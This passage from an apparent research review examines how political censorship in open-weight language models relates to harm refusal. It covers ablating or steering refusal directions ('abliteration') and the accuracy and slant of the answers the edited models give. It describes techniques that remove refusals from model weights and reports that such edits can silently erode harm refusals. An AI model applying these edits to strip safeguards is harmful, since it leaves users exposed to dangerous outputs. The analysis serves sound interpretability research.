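The failed transfer is weaker evidence than it appears, because nothing in training makes the 1,000th number in Qwen's activations mean the same thing as the 1,000th number in GLM's. Two models could therefore organize politics and harm in the same way and still have political directions with a cosine near zero. The test also started with only five refusals, so any edit had few to remove. A better test would use two models that share an origin. DeepSeek-R1-7B began as a Qwen2.5 model of the same size, so their coordinates should still roughly correspond, but Frank reports no transfer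 between them.

### Why perpendicular directions can still interact

If the political and harm directions are perpendicular, ablating one leaves the component along the other unchanged at the point of the edit, but not necessarily in later layers. If they are not perpendicular, the edit changes both components. For a unit political direction v and a unit harm direction u, ablating v from an activation h subtracts (h·v)(v·u) from the component along u, where v·u is the cosine similarity. If the political component is 10, ablation reduces the harm component by 0.6 at a cosine of 0.06 and by 9.3 at a cosine of 0.93.

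Later layers compute new values from the edited activation. If one of them adds half of the politics number to the harm number, the political prompt goes from (2, 0, 0) to (2, 1, 0) without ablation. Ablating politics first leaves (0, 0, 0), so the harm number stays at 0. Editing along the politics axis therefore changes the later harm number, even though the two axes are perpendicular.

Representational independence is a stricter standard that takes this into account. Two directions are representationally independent if ablating either one doesn't change how closely activations in later layers align with the other. Frank reports cosines for his political and harm directions but no such test.

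A low cosine is expected by default, since random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. Yi barely censors, yet its angles are similar to those of models that do censor. The angle therefore provides little evidence about how censorship works.

A shared output is even harder to detect because Frank sorted his prompts by subject, not by whether the model refused them. If the toy model refuses every political prompt, the political direction after the last step is (2, 0, 2) and the harm direction is (0, 3, 3), with a cosine of 0.5. If it refuses only one political prompt in ten, the average political activation is (2, 0, 0.2) and the cosine drops to 0.07. Most of Frank's models refuse few political prompts, so all of them could have a shared output and still produce the small numbers in the table. Low refusal rates could also explain why GLM-4's cosine falls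 at later layers, where a shared output should raise it.

Harm refusal doesn't have a unique direction to compare with political censorship. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* reports cones of refusal directions with up to five dimensions in every model tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. A cone is the set of directions made by adding together a few perpendicular ones with weights of zero or more. The researchers sampled 256 directions from each cone, ablated them and measured how often the model then complied with harmful requests.

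Two perpendicular directions can therefore both control harm refusal. A political direction could be perpendicular to one estimate of the harm direction and still lie within the cone. Frank acknowledges that his harm direction captures only part of what controls refusal. His earlier estimate, from eight pairs of prompts, had a cosine of only 0.19 to 0.44 with his later estimate from 120 pairs.

He also has some evidence that the two directions interact, even though the cosine between them is about 0.05 in Qwen3-8B. He states that ablating the model's harm direction removes political censorship, which a shared output would predict if that direction tracks refusing as well as recognizing harm. But in his own count of 48 replies after that edit, 35% were still refusals and another 23% evaded the question in the government's favor. After he ablated the political direction, none of 96 replies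 was a refusal and 1% were evasive.

The 48 replies come from a sweep of edit strengths, including weak ones that leave most refusals in place, and Frank gives no refusal rate for those prompts before editing. If the prompts were mainly the Tiananmen questions, which Qwen3-8B almost always refuses, editing the harm direction removed a large share of the refusals but not all of them. A partial effect would fit political censorship and harm refusal sharing an output, with censorship also having a route of its own. Because the edits were stronger than plain ablation, it would also fit the simpler explanation that pushing a model hard toward the harmless side makes it more compliant about everything. Frank calls the shared mechanism an interpretive hypothesis, not a confirmed finding.

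For DeepSeek-R1-7B and Phi-4-mini, he reports that political censorship and harm refusal are fully independent. The evidence is 32 replies per condition, pooled across those two models and GLM-4 and coded by a human reader. Six replies were evasive before editing, four after political ablation and five after harm ablation. Differences of one or two replies are too small to establish independence or rule it out.

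Frank's experiments also do not show that harm refusals survive the removal of a political direction. He writes that they do in most of his models and cites his ablation results as causal evidence, but those results are for political prompts. He reports no refusal rates for harmful requests after the edit.

### Steering against political refusals and testing harm refusals

Unlike Frank's work, *Refusal Steering* measures whether a model steered against political refusals still refuses harmful requests. García-Ferrero and colleagues steered Qwen3-Next-80B this way and then gave it the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. In their best-known result, refusals of sensitive prompts about China fell from 92.4% to 23.8%, while refusals of harmful requests stayed at 99%.

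That run is one of eight on the same model. They used four estimators and two contrast sets, and the table lists all eight in order of how many political refusals remained.

| Estimator and contrast set | Political refusals | Harm refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 92.4% | 99% |
| Weighted ridge, broader data | 23.8% | 99% |
| Ridge, China-only data | 27.1% | 82% |
| Difference in means, China-only data | 33.2% | 81% |
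| Weighted, broader data | 33.7% | 84% |
| Weighted ridge, China-only data | 47.4% | 90% |
| Weighted, China-only data | 55.0% | 91% |
| Difference in means, broader data | 58.8% | 92% |
| Ridge, broader data | 67.1% | 87% |

Apart from the first run, political refusal and harm refusal mostly fell together. Harm refusal fell by 15 to 18 points in the three runs where about a third or less of political refusals remained, and by 7 to 9 points in three of the four weaker runs. With 100 test prompts, a difference of a few points could be chance, but a fall from 99% to 81% could not. In this model, most ways of estimating a political refusal direction evidently produce one that overlaps with harm refusal.

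The exception still matters because a single good run shows that separation is possible. García-Ferrero and colleagues did not tune it to protect harm refusals. Their automatic search looked for settings that reduced political refusals while changing the model's ordinary answers as little as possible, and it did not use JailbreakBench. But they singled out this run from the eight after seeing both scores, and nobody knows whether a different sample of prompts would give the same result. It also had the lowest score of the eight on engineering questions, so the edit affected more than political refusals.

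The meaning of the 99% is somewhat uncertain because the judge's rubric counts garbled or uselessly vague answers as refusals, so a damaged reply to a harmful request would count as a preserved refusal.

The researchers then used the best-performing method on two 4-billion-parameter Qwen models. Political refusals again fell steeply, though by less than in the larger model. Harm refusals, which had not fallen in the larger model, fell by 20 points in one small model and 44 in the other.

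| Model | Political refusals | Harm refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 80B, reasoning | 92.4% → 23.8% | 99% → 99% |
| 4B, reasoning | 81.5% → 34.7% | 98% → 78% |
| 4B, no reasoning | 89.1% → 32.7% | 99% → 55% |

García-Ferrero and colleagues attribute the difference to model size. They believe the 80B model has enough capacity to represent different kinds of refusal separately, while the 4B models compress them into similar representations. They did not compare the representations directly, for instance by estimating a harm direction in each model and measuring its cosine similarity with the political direction.

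Size cannot be the whole explanation, since one 4B model kept 23 points more of its harm refusals than the other. The 80B model with a plain difference in means kept 81%, about as much as the 4B reasoning model, so changing the estimator and contrast set mattered nearly as much as a twentyfold difference in parameters. Frank's cosines are also evidence that small models can keep censorship and harm refusal separate, since Phi-4-mini has only 3.8 billion parameters and its directions were nearly perpendicular. That comparison is imperfect because Frank's directions track subjects and García-Ferrero's track refusals.

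Reasoning may partly explain the results. A model that reasons before it replies has another chance to recognize a dangerous request after an edit has weakened its initial tendency to refuse. Both reasoning models kept more harm refusals than the model without reasoning. However, the comparison includes no large model that answers directly, so the effects of size and reasoning can't be separated. The 80B model also differs in architecture. It is a mixture of experts, in which only part of the network processes each token.

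Tuning might also explain the difference between the models. The search chose a weaker push across many layers of the 80B model and a stronger push in a few layers of the 4B models. A concentrated push may do more damage to other behaviors. The researchers tried only one estimator on the 4B models, and a different one might have preserved their harm refusals, since changing the estimator changed the result in the 80B model.

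The contrast set could also have affected how much the direction overlaps with harm refusal. If harmful requests are on the refused side, the direction should capture refusing in general. If they are on neither side, nothing in the set specifically keeps the direction from overlapping with harm refusal. García-Ferrero and colleagues write that they merged the broader data with a collection that includes harmful requests. But the 1,497 politically sensitive and 3,712 ordinary prompts they list add up to their stated total of 5,209, so it is unclear which group, if either, contains the harmful requests. This matters most for the 99% result, which came from that dataset.

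All three researchers work for Multiverse Computing, a company. They did publish their code, so other groups can repeat the comparison.

When the researchers added the direction to the 80B model instead of subtracting it, refusals of political questions rose at lower strengths than refusals of general prompts. A general refusal direction would produce the same pattern if political questions started closer to the refusal threshold, so this result doesn't show that the direction is specifically political. Suppose a model refuses whenever its component along the direction exceeds 5, and political prompts start at 3 and general ones at 0. Adding 3 moves them to 6 and 3, so the model refuses only the political prompts. Adding 6 moves them to 9 and 6, so it refuses both. Political questions probably did start closer to the threshold, since the unedited model already refused 25% of them.

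Testing borderline nonpolitical requests, such as questions about medication doses, would help to separate these accounts. Adding a little of the direction should raise refusals of political questions under either account, but should raise refusals of the nonpolitical requests only if the direction is a general refusal direction. García-Ferrero and colleagues suggest using such directions to keep a model out of political discussion, and note that doing this reliably would require more careful data or a mechanism that applies the edit only to relevant prompts.

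### Refusing a subject and refusing a request

Some political prompts ask for things that a model might refuse on safety grounds, whatever the country. A study that counts these refusals as censorship will find overlap with harm refusal simply because some of its prompts are harmful.

Frank found a behavioral sign of this difference by writing his broader set of political prompts at four levels of hostility, from neutral questions to provocations. Chinese models refused even plain questions such as what happened at Tiananmen Square, whereas Microsoft's Phi-4-mini refused only the accusatory and provocative versions. He interprets refusal based on subject as censorship and refusal based on tone as a result of ordinary safety training.

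In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) tried to separate political censorship from harm refusal by rewriting the prompts. They built a set of 3,600 politically sensitive requests. Half came from tweets that the platform had removed or that governments had asked it to withhold, and half came from prompts about Chinese politics, adapted to six countries. For each request, GPT-4o extracted the underlying topics, and the researchers asked each model only whether it could answer questions about those topics. They treat a refusal of this second version as censorship because the request is no longer harmful.

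| Model | Refused the explicit request | Refused the topic alone |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.1% | 26.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 38.7% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o | 37.4% | 7.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.5% | 0.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 25.8% | 11.8% |
| OLMo 7B | 21.0% | 2.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 20.5% | 7.0% |

When the prompts kept only the topic, seven-eighths of Qwen 2.5 32B's refusals disappeared, so most of them depended on what the user wanted done. The rate for Llama 3.1 8B is unreliable because Yadav and colleagues leave out irrelevant or nonsensical replies, which made up 87% of that model's replies to the topic questions.

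DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-70B by training Llama 3.3 70B further. The resulting model refused fewer explicit requests than Llama but about twelve times as many bare topics. If one mechanism controlled both kinds of refusal, the further training should have moved both rates in the same direction.

Both differences reverse if we also count the partial refusals that Yadav and colleagues record, in which the response includes an objection but still helps. DeepSeek's version fully or partly refuses 48.0% of explicit requests, compared with 41.8% for Llama, and 18.3% of bare topics, compared with 20.8% for Llama. Complete refusals are the better measure of censorship, because a user who gets a partial refusal still gets an answer. But because of the reversal, the comparison is suggestive evidence at best.

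### Erasing the concept of politics

Yadav and colleagues then edited activations in Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 7B using LEACE, which changes activations just enough to prevent any linear classifier from telling two groups of prompts apart better than chance. This requires removing the difference between the groups' mean activations, so LEACE is closer to directional ablation than to steering.

Their contrast set suits this question better than most. It compares 150 politically sensitive prompts with 150 harmful but nonpolitical prompts about subjects that various cultures consider taboo. Both groups are meant to be harmful, so harm should largely cancel out, leaving what is specifically political.

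After the edit, the refusal rate on the full set of political prompts fell from 63.1% to 14.9% in Llama and from 21.0% to 9.4% in OLMo. The researchers describe OLMo as relatively insensitive to politics because its rate fell by fewer points, although it still fell by more than half.

The results suggest that something specific to politics contributes to refusal, even in models from outside China. If politics and harm shared a single direction, removing what distinguishes them should have left most refusals in place. The results would fit either separate directions or a shared output with a political input. A single shared direction is still possible if Llama represented the political prompts as more harmful than the taboo ones, because the edit would then have removed some of the harm signal too.

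Damage to the models is a more serious alternative explanation. The refusal rate leaves out failed replies, and Yadav and colleagues don't report how many replies failed after the edit. They report that LlamaGuard 3, a safety classifier built on a language model, gave no usable output after the same edit. If the edit also made Llama 3.1 8B produce more nonsense, the drop in refusals would overstate how many more political prompts the model answered.

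They checked the erasure with another classifier, which distinguished the two groups perfectly before the edit. Afterward it did no better than guessing, with 46% accuracy in OLMo and 35% in Llama, so the edit did remove the linear signal for politics. The refusal rate on the 150 nonpolitical harmful prompts is missing. If that rate stayed high, the experiment would be good evidence that politics has its own input to refusal, but a collapse would mean the edit had disabled refusal generally.

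### Which arrangement fits best

A single direction for both behaviors is the least likely arrangement. It is hard to reconcile with three findings. The cosines were near zero in four of Frank's models, the 80B run kept 99% of harm refusals, and the smaller DeepSeek models reason before refusing harmful requests but not before refusing political ones. Only early GLM-4 resembles this arrangement, and the resemblance depends on the choice of prompts.

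Fully separate directions would explain those three observations, but not why harm refusals fell in seven of the eight runs on the 80B model and in both 4B models. Imprecise estimates could explain those drops. Even if the model stores political and harm refusal separately, a direction estimated from refused and answered prompts may include some of both. A better estimator would then remove the overlap, and the 99% run may have used one.

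A shared output explains the falls in harm refusal more directly. García-Ferrero and colleagues sorted prompts by whether the model refused them, so their directions should contain whatever produces refusals, and steering against that would weaken harm refusal too. A shared output also explains how Frank could find perpendicular directions in Qwen3-8B and still see political refusals apparently weaken when he ablated the harm direction. It fits the results of Joad and colleagues across 11 kinds of refusal, where adding directions at quite different angles had almost the same effect. A shared output is therefore the best fit, although the evidence for it in Chinese models is indirect, and the 80B result suggests that political prompts can be separated from harmful ones before the signals merge.

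Whether political censorship and harm refusal share a direction may also vary between models. DeepSeek built its 70B model from a Llama chat model that already refused harmful requests, so political training may have extended the existing refusal mechanism to new topics or created a separate one. DeepSeek's Qwen-based models started from versions without refusal training, so they may have learned both kinds of refusal together. Alibaba's and Zhipu's models may differ from these.

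A direct test would estimate two directions in one model. The political direction would contrast political prompts that the model refuses with political prompts that it answers, and the harm direction would do the same with harmful prompts. Researchers would then ablate each direction separately at a strength of 1 and measure both political and harm refusals each time. García-Ferrero and colleagues measured both kinds of refusal after steering against political refusals, but they did not steer against harm refusals. Frank ablated both directions but reports results only for political prompts, and Yadav and colleagues measured political prompts after a single edit.

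Until someone completes that test, a user who removes political refusals from a model cannot assume that its harm refusals are intact. The 4B model that lost nearly half its harm refusals kept almost all its ability in mathematics and programming, so ordinary benchmarks would not have revealed the loss.

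## What models say once political refusals are removed

A model that no longer refuses a political question may answer it accurately, give a state-aligned answer or confabulate. An accurate answer suggests that the model had learned the facts and that the edit removed what kept it from giving them. A state-aligned answer suggests that the model learned the slant separately from the refusal, so removing the refusal left the slant in place. A confabulated answer suggests that the model never learned the facts or that the edit damaged its access to them.

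A falling refusal rate does not show whether the new answers are accurate, invented, or official talking points. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 political questions and answers the other 60 with official talking points. If an edit turns the 40 refusals into more talking points, the refusal rate falls from 40% to zero, but users learn nothing new. The rate would also fall to zero if the 40 new answers were all accurate or all invented.

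### Three models with little to remove

Frank had a human reader code replies from GLM-4, DeepSeek-R1-7B and Phi-4-mini for evasion, and those replies also show how accurate the models were. The table converts his percentages for all the categories into numbers of replies, out of 32 per condition.

| Reply | Unedited | Political direction ablated | Harm direction ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 15 | 17 | 14 |
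| Partly factual | 5 | 7 | 11 |
| Evasive in the government's favor | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Confabulated | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Not in these categories | 1 | 0 | 0 |

He concludes that removing the censorship from these models leaves a model that simply answers the question. Accurate replies rose from 46.9% to 53.1% and evasive ones fell from 18.8% to 12.5%, but each change is only two replies out of 32. If every reply had an even chance of being accurate, two groups of 32 would typically differ by about three accurate replies, so chance could easily produce a difference of two. To be statistically significant by the usual standard, the number of accurate replies would have had to rise from 15 to about 23. Even after the edit, nearly half the replies were not fully accurate.

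The unedited models also had little censorship to remove. The three models refused at most once in 32 replies, since the only reply outside the table's main categories was presumably a refusal. The panel therefore cannot show what a model says in place of a refusal. GLM-4 and Phi-4-mini had the two lowest slant scores of the nine models Frank compared, so only DeepSeek-R1-7B, which gave about a third of the replies, is a real test.

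The number of accurate or partly factual replies rose from 20 before any edit to 24 after political ablation and 25 after harm ablation, so the small improvement was not specific to the political direction.

The small number of replies is a bigger problem than errors in classifying them. Two readers classified the 96 replies and disagreed on 19, but 12 of those disagreements were about whether a reply was partly factual or generic filler. The readers agreed closely on which replies were accurate and which were evasive.

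The panel does support the narrower claim that the edit did not make these models invent history. None of the 32 replies after political ablation described the wrong event. With so few replies, the true rate of such errors could still be as high as about 9%, but that is far below the rate Frank found in his fourth model.

### Invented history in Qwen3-8B

The fourth model, Qwen3-8B, stopped refusing after political ablation, but only one of its 96 replies was accurate. It described Pearl Harbor when asked about Tiananmen, and Waterloo when asked about the Hundred Flowers campaign, a brief period in the 1950s when Mao Zedong invited criticism of the Communist Party.

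In Frank's breakdown, 39% of the replies gave a wrong event and 20% a wrong date, so the better figure for invented facts is 59%. He writes that 72% contained a wrong event or date, but the total reaches about 72% only if it includes the 14% that were generic filler and had lost the topic. Another 19% were garbled.

He attributes the result to entanglement between the facts and the censorship rule in Qwen3-8B. The other three models supposedly keep them apart.

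His way of estimating the direction could produce the same result in a model that stores the subject and the censorship rule separately. Consider a toy activation with one number for the subject of Chinese protests and another for the rule. A question about Tiananmen is (4, 4) and a neutral question about another subject is (0, 0). The difference between them is (4, 4), so ablating that direction turns (4, 4) into (0, 0) and removes both the subject and the rule. If the neutral question had been an uncensored one about Chinese protests, at (4, 0), the difference would have been (0, 4). Ablating that direction turns (4, 4) into (4, 0), which removes the rule and keeps the subject.

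Frank's neutral questions were about unrelated subjects, as in the first case. The confabulation persisted after he removed the political direction's overlap with five other abilities, but historical knowledge was not one of them, so the direction would still have contained the subject matter. The contrast set cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the other three models produced no wrong events.

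The size of the edit may also be a cause, because all 96 replies come from edits that subtract more than plain ablation does. At a strength of 8, the toy activation (4, 4) becomes (−28, −28). The resulting activation strongly indicates some other subject, which could be why the model wrote about Pearl Harbor.

Frank's control for general damage was to ablate the harm refusal direction in the same model. This produced no wrong events in 48 replies, although 15% were garbled. The result is evidence against general damage, but the control may have been a gentler edit. Political questions may have a much smaller component along the harm direction, in which case ablating it moved their activations less. More than a third of the replies were still refusals, which also suggests this.

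The errors suggest a combination of the two explanations. General damage should mostly produce garbled text, but fewer than a fifth of the replies were garbled. About twice as many described the wrong event, as if the edited model had kept the general topic of history but lost the specific event. This is consistent with a direction that contains the subject and an edit that pushes activations far from it. It does not show that the facts and the rule are inseparable in Qwen3-8B.

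Other evidence suggests they can be separated. When Jiralerspong and Bricken subtracted the direction of a Communist Party feature from the same model, its answer about Tiananmen became more truthful. This result covers a single question, but they found the direction without contrasting political questions with unrelated ones.

Frank has not shown a political direction for Qwen3-8B that ends refusals while keeping the model's answers accurate. The edits that ended its refusals also made it invent history, and the direction he estimated from a broader set of subjects left most refusals in place.

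### Ninety questions with a list of facts

A test can measure accuracy more precisely if researchers know in advance which facts a good answer should contain. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues built such a test for two Alibaba models, Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking.

The researchers had GPT-5.2 write 960 questions on 12 subjects, including Falun Gong, the Great Leap Forward and Xinjiang. Qwen3-32B answered each question five times, and GPT-4.1 scored the answers for accuracy. The researchers kept 100 of the lowest-scoring questions, using ten to tune their methods and 90 for the test.

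The researchers then collected 20 answers to each question from GPT-4.1 mini, an uncensored model from OpenAI, and split them into individual claims. They kept a claim if it appeared in at least three of the 20 answers and a second model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, judged it correct. This left more than 1,500 facts. For example, the facts for the question of why police detained Liu Xiaobo in 2008 include his role in drafting Charter 08, a manifesto for democratic freedoms.

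Each model answered every question ten times. Gemini checked whether each answer stated a fact, contradicted it or left it out. A fact counted as recovered if more of the ten answers stated it than contradicted it, and as contradicted if the reverse was true.

One tested method removed the harm refusal direction from the weights. A table in the appendix compares what appears to be this edit, labeled "Anti-refusal", with two of the other methods.

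| Method | 32B: recovered | 32B: contradicted | 8B: recovered | 8B: contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 68.8% | 22.2% | 26.5% | 43.8% |
| Harm refusal direction removed | 85.7% | 9.0% | 42.5% | 38.0% |
| Steering toward truthfulness | 84.9% | 9.9% | 39.5% | 37.0% |
| Fine-tuning on honesty data | 77.3% | 16.6% | 73.2% | 20.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, for comparison | 97.8% | 0.8% | 97.8% | 0.8% |

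Removing the direction cut the refusal rate from 6.4% to 0.8% in the 32B model and from 17.6% to 0.6% in the 8B model. Although both models now rarely refused, their answers differed in accuracy. The 32B model recovered 86% of the facts, while the 8B model recovered 43% and contradicted nearly as many.

The two models also improved in different ways. In the 32B model, the share of facts it recovered rose by 17 percentage points and the share it contradicted fell by 13, so the edit seems to have replaced falsehoods with facts. In the 8B model, the share recovered rose by 16 points, but the share contradicted fell by only 6. Most of that gain came from facts the model had previously left out, and most of the falsehoods remained.

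Casademunt and colleagues fine-tuned the 8B model on examples of honesty unrelated to Chinese politics, such as an assistant that answers honestly despite instructions to deceive. The fine-tuned model recovered 73% of the facts, up from 26% for the unedited model with its reasoning turned off. Removing the refusal direction achieved only about a third of that gain. The fine-tuning data contained none of these facts, so the model must have already learned them, including many that the edited version left out.

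Removing the direction recovered more facts than the honesty training did in the 32B model, but fewer in the 8B model. The researchers suggest that the 8B model may be more heavily censored or less capable, but did not test why the methods ranked differently.

Some of the improvement after the edit may come from repair training. The researchers downloaded the edited models ready-made, and they had already received light repair training. When the researchers trained their own models on ordinary chat data, truthfulness rose even though the data were not about honesty. A fair control would give an unedited model the same repair training.

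Casademunt and colleagues selected questions by scoring the 32B model's answers, with 0 for a false answer, 50 for a refusal and 100 for a correct answer. They chose questions with the lowest scores, which favored those the model answered falsely over those it always refused, and they preferred questions it sometimes answered correctly. They expect that removing the refusal direction would easily beat the other methods on questions that a model always refuses. Their results therefore mostly show whether the edit corrects false answers, which is a harder test than whether it ends refusals.

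Qwen3-32B can evidently recognize many of its own false answers as false, even though it gives them when a user asks the question directly. When the researchers showed the model its own answers as if another model had written them, it flagged 81% of the untruthful ones as false and only 8% of the truthful ones. GPT-4.1 mini did only a little better, at 90% and 6%.

All the facts come from American models, so the scores measure agreement with an American model's account. This hardly matters for a question such as when Li Hongzhi, the founder of Falun Gong, left China, but it matters more for questions about motives or a policy's consequences, where a list of facts may leave out legitimate disagreement.

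### What the 80B result leaves open

García-Ferrero and colleagues acknowledge in *Refusal Steering* that they measured refusal, not whether the answers were correct. Their best-known result, the steep fall in the 80B model's political refusals, therefore shows that the model responded differently but not that its answers were true.

This is still better evidence than a count of stock apologies, because their judge also counted official talking points as refusals. One of their examples is a reply about China's internet that praises a "socialist core values-driven internet environment" without declining to answer. If the judge was reliable, the steered model gave fewer state-aligned answers as well as fewer apologies. But the judge would probably have counted a fluent answer with the wrong date or event as a success, and those were the most common errors in Frank's edited Qwen3-8B.

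García-Ferrero and colleagues write that the steered models often give balanced answers, but they support this with examples instead of a measurement. Steering cannot restore a subject that is missing from a model's training text, but they doubt such gaps are common, because pretraining uses so much text that removing every trace of a subject would be very difficult. The fine-tuned 8B model recovered 73% of the facts in its test, which supports their view for the well-known subjects tested but is little evidence about obscure ones.

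### Slant after abliteration

Ko (2026), in *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, measured political slant before and after a refusal direction was removed. He compared Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, from the American company NVIDIA, with abliterated versions of each that other people had published.

Ko wrote or collected 22 pairs of opposing statements. Sixteen pairs were about Taiwan's status, three were about the events of 1989, and three were controls about Japan, New Zealand and South Korea. In each political pair, one statement matched the Chinese government's position and the other matched the documented record of 1989 or what Ko calls the constitutional and governing reality of the Republic of China, Taiwan's official name. He asked the models whether each statement was true. The score is the probability of a "yes" to the second statement minus the probability of a "yes" to the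 government's. A score of 1 means the model always rejects the Chinese government's position, −1 means it always accepts it, and 0 means it does not distinguish between the two statements. The table gives the average scores in English.

| Subject | Qwen, original | Qwen, abliterated | Bolt, original | Bolt, abliterated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan's status | −0.15 | +0.20 | +0.57 | +0.62 |
| Events of 1989 | +0.06 | +0.67 | +0.43 | +0.49 |
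| Other countries | +0.94 | +0.98 | +0.99 | +0.99 |

Abliteration changed Qwen's answers about 1989 the most. The original model refused in 23 of 27 replies to open questions about the events in English and Chinese, and none of the replies mentioned that the army had fired on civilians. The abliterated model never refused. Abliteration also raised the model's English score on the pair of statements about whether the army fired on civilians from 0.14 to 0.85. This is good evidence that the refusals had been suppressing facts the model had already learned.

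The change was smaller for Taiwan. When asked in English whether Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China, the original Qwen answered yes with a probability of 0.90 and the abliterated one with 0.80. The phrase "an inalienable part of China" or a close equivalent appeared in 166 of the original model's 243 open answers and in 115 after the edit.

The results for the two subjects probably differ because the original model mostly refused to discuss 1989 but answered questions about Taiwan with official statements. Cyberey and Evans found the same pattern in DeepSeek's smaller models. Removing a refusal direction should have the most effect on questions the model had refused to answer.

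The abliterated Qwen did not become neutral even on the events of 1989. Five of its 27 answers used official names for the events, such as "political turmoil", and in Ko's examples the model does not attribute these names to the government. In simplified Chinese, the script used on the mainland, the model accepted the statement that the events were a "counter-revolutionary riot" with a probability of 0.60 and the opposing statement, that they were a peaceful movement for democracy, with a probability of 0.67.

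The wording of the statements affected the scores almost as much as the edit did. When Ko replaced "Taiwan" with "the Republic of China (Taiwan)", the probability that the abliterated Qwen would call it part of the People's Republic fell from 0.80 to 0.09 in English. When he asked whether the Republic of China (Taiwan) is a sovereign state, the probability of a yes was only 0.05. The model seems to have learned the slogan about Taiwan as a fixed phrase, and changing the name weakened it without producing the opposite view.

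The comparison has several weaknesses. Ko is a member of Taiwan's parliament, and the score for Taiwan's status measures agreement with one side of a political dispute. The statements about 1989 are closer to a test of accuracy, but there are only three pairs. Ko counted phrases in the open answers and read the matches himself, and human coders have not yet checked the answers independently.

The models were also quantized, with most of their weights rounded to about 2 bits. Ko checked every block of weights and found changes only in the blocks the editors had named. But in Qwen, 89 of the 144 changed blocks also used a more precise number format than the original. Changing the number format alone had restored refusals in Perplexity's model, so the difference between the two Qwen versions may not come entirely from removing the direction.

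### More agreement without a change of view

An edit can also change a model's answers in ways unrelated to censorship. The original Bolt refused only once in 243 replies to Ko's open questions, so abliteration had almost no refusals to remove. It still made the model more likely to say yes. In English, the probability of a yes rose from 0.29 to 0.58 for "Is Taiwan a country?" and from 0.13 to 0.26 for "Does Taiwan belong to the PRC?"

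A researcher would conclude from the first question alone that the edit had uncensored the model, and from the second alone that it had made the model more favorable to Beijing. Ko's paired statements mostly cancel out the model's general tendency to agree, and Bolt's scores changed by only about 0.05.

*Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) found a similar side effect in a betting task with no political content. The unedited models, from Google's Gemma family and Alibaba's Qwen family, never refused in 10,800 decisions, so any difference in the abliterated versions must have been a side effect. The abliterated Gemma bet on a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the abliterated Qwen did so 7.4 points more often. The edit also made Gemma express less confidence and Qwen express more.

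These results are a reason to be cautious about small changes in political answers after any edit to the refusal direction. A model that has become more optimistic or more agreeable may answer differently about Taiwan or Xinjiang even if it is just as censored as before. The large changes in Qwen's answers about 1989 are harder to explain this way, because the probability of a yes fell for the government's statements and rose for the others.

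### Looking for a direction for slant

If a model's answers are still slanted after its refusals are removed, a researcher might look for a separate direction that controls the slant. The party-alignment feature in Qwen3-8B is one candidate, although the evidence for its effect on accuracy comes from one question about Tiananmen.

Ko tried to build another direction from the effect of the name "Republic of China (Taiwan)" on the models' answers. Adding it raised scores on new statements by only 0.04 to 0.06 on his scale from −1 to 1. Subtracting it lowered scores by more, so the direction was better at strengthening the government's position than at weakening it.

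Partisan slant about American politics can also survive the removal of one direction. *The Amplifying Mirror* (2026) identified a direction for the difference between left and right in a language model and ablated it while the model completed unfinished sentences. The model then described Senator Bernie Sanders neutrally, but its sentence about Medicare for All still had a conservative slant, and its sentences about repealing Obamacare and expanding the Supreme Court still leaned left. The paper suggests that partisanship may need more than one direction, or that the model learned its lean from so much text that the lean is spread throughout the weights. A handful of completions is too few to show which is right, but either explanation would also account for slant about China that remains after a researcher removes one direction.

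Adding a system prompt worked much better than adding a direction. Ko gave the abliterated Qwen a four-sentence prompt stating that Taiwan is a sovereign state outside Beijing's jurisdiction and that the model could explain Beijing's claims but not present them as fact. The model's English score on Taiwan's status rose from 0.20 to 0.93. Its score on the events of 1989 also rose, from 0.67 to 0.82, though the prompt did not mention them.

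As Ko points out, the prompt told the model the facts he then asked about, so the result shows how readily the model follows what it has just read. A prompt with the opposite claims would presumably work too. In tests by Casademunt and colleagues, a prompt that only asked for honesty did much less, raising the share of facts recovered from 68.8% to 76.1% in the 32B model and from 26.5% to 26.9% in the 8B model.

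## Whether censorship and its removal depend on language

A model may answer a political question in English and refuse the same question in Chinese. A researcher who tests an edited model only in English could then report that the censorship is gone when it remains in Chinese. Whether a model censors differently depending on the language of the question is separate from whether a direction estimated in one language works in another. So far, the evidence on the second question comes from refusals of harmful requests.

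### The same subjects in English and Chinese

Frank put political questions to eight open-weight models in English and Chinese. The 32 English prompts ranged from neutral questions to provocations, while the 16 Chinese prompts were all accusatory or provocative. The table shows his percentages converted into numbers of refusals.

| Model | Refused in English (of 32) | Refused in Chinese (of 16) |
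|---|---|---|
| GLM-Z1 | 0 | 3 |
| GLM-4 | 0 | 3 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0 | 0 |

GLM-Z1 showed the clearest difference between languages. It gave detailed and accurate answers to all 32 English prompts, including provocative ones about Tiananmen, but refused 18.8% of the Chinese prompts. The refused prompts were about Tiananmen, Hong Kong and censorship. A lack of knowledge cannot explain these refusals, because the model gave the facts in English.

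The two sets differ in tone as well as language. This does not matter for the first four models in the table, which refused none of the English prompts, including the accusatory and provocative ones. It matters for Qwen3-8B, which refused four prompts in each language. If its four English refusals were all among the 16 harsher prompts, its refusal rate on comparable questions was 25% in both languages. Qwen2.5-7B did not refuse more in Chinese either, and the Qwen3.5 models refused no prompts.

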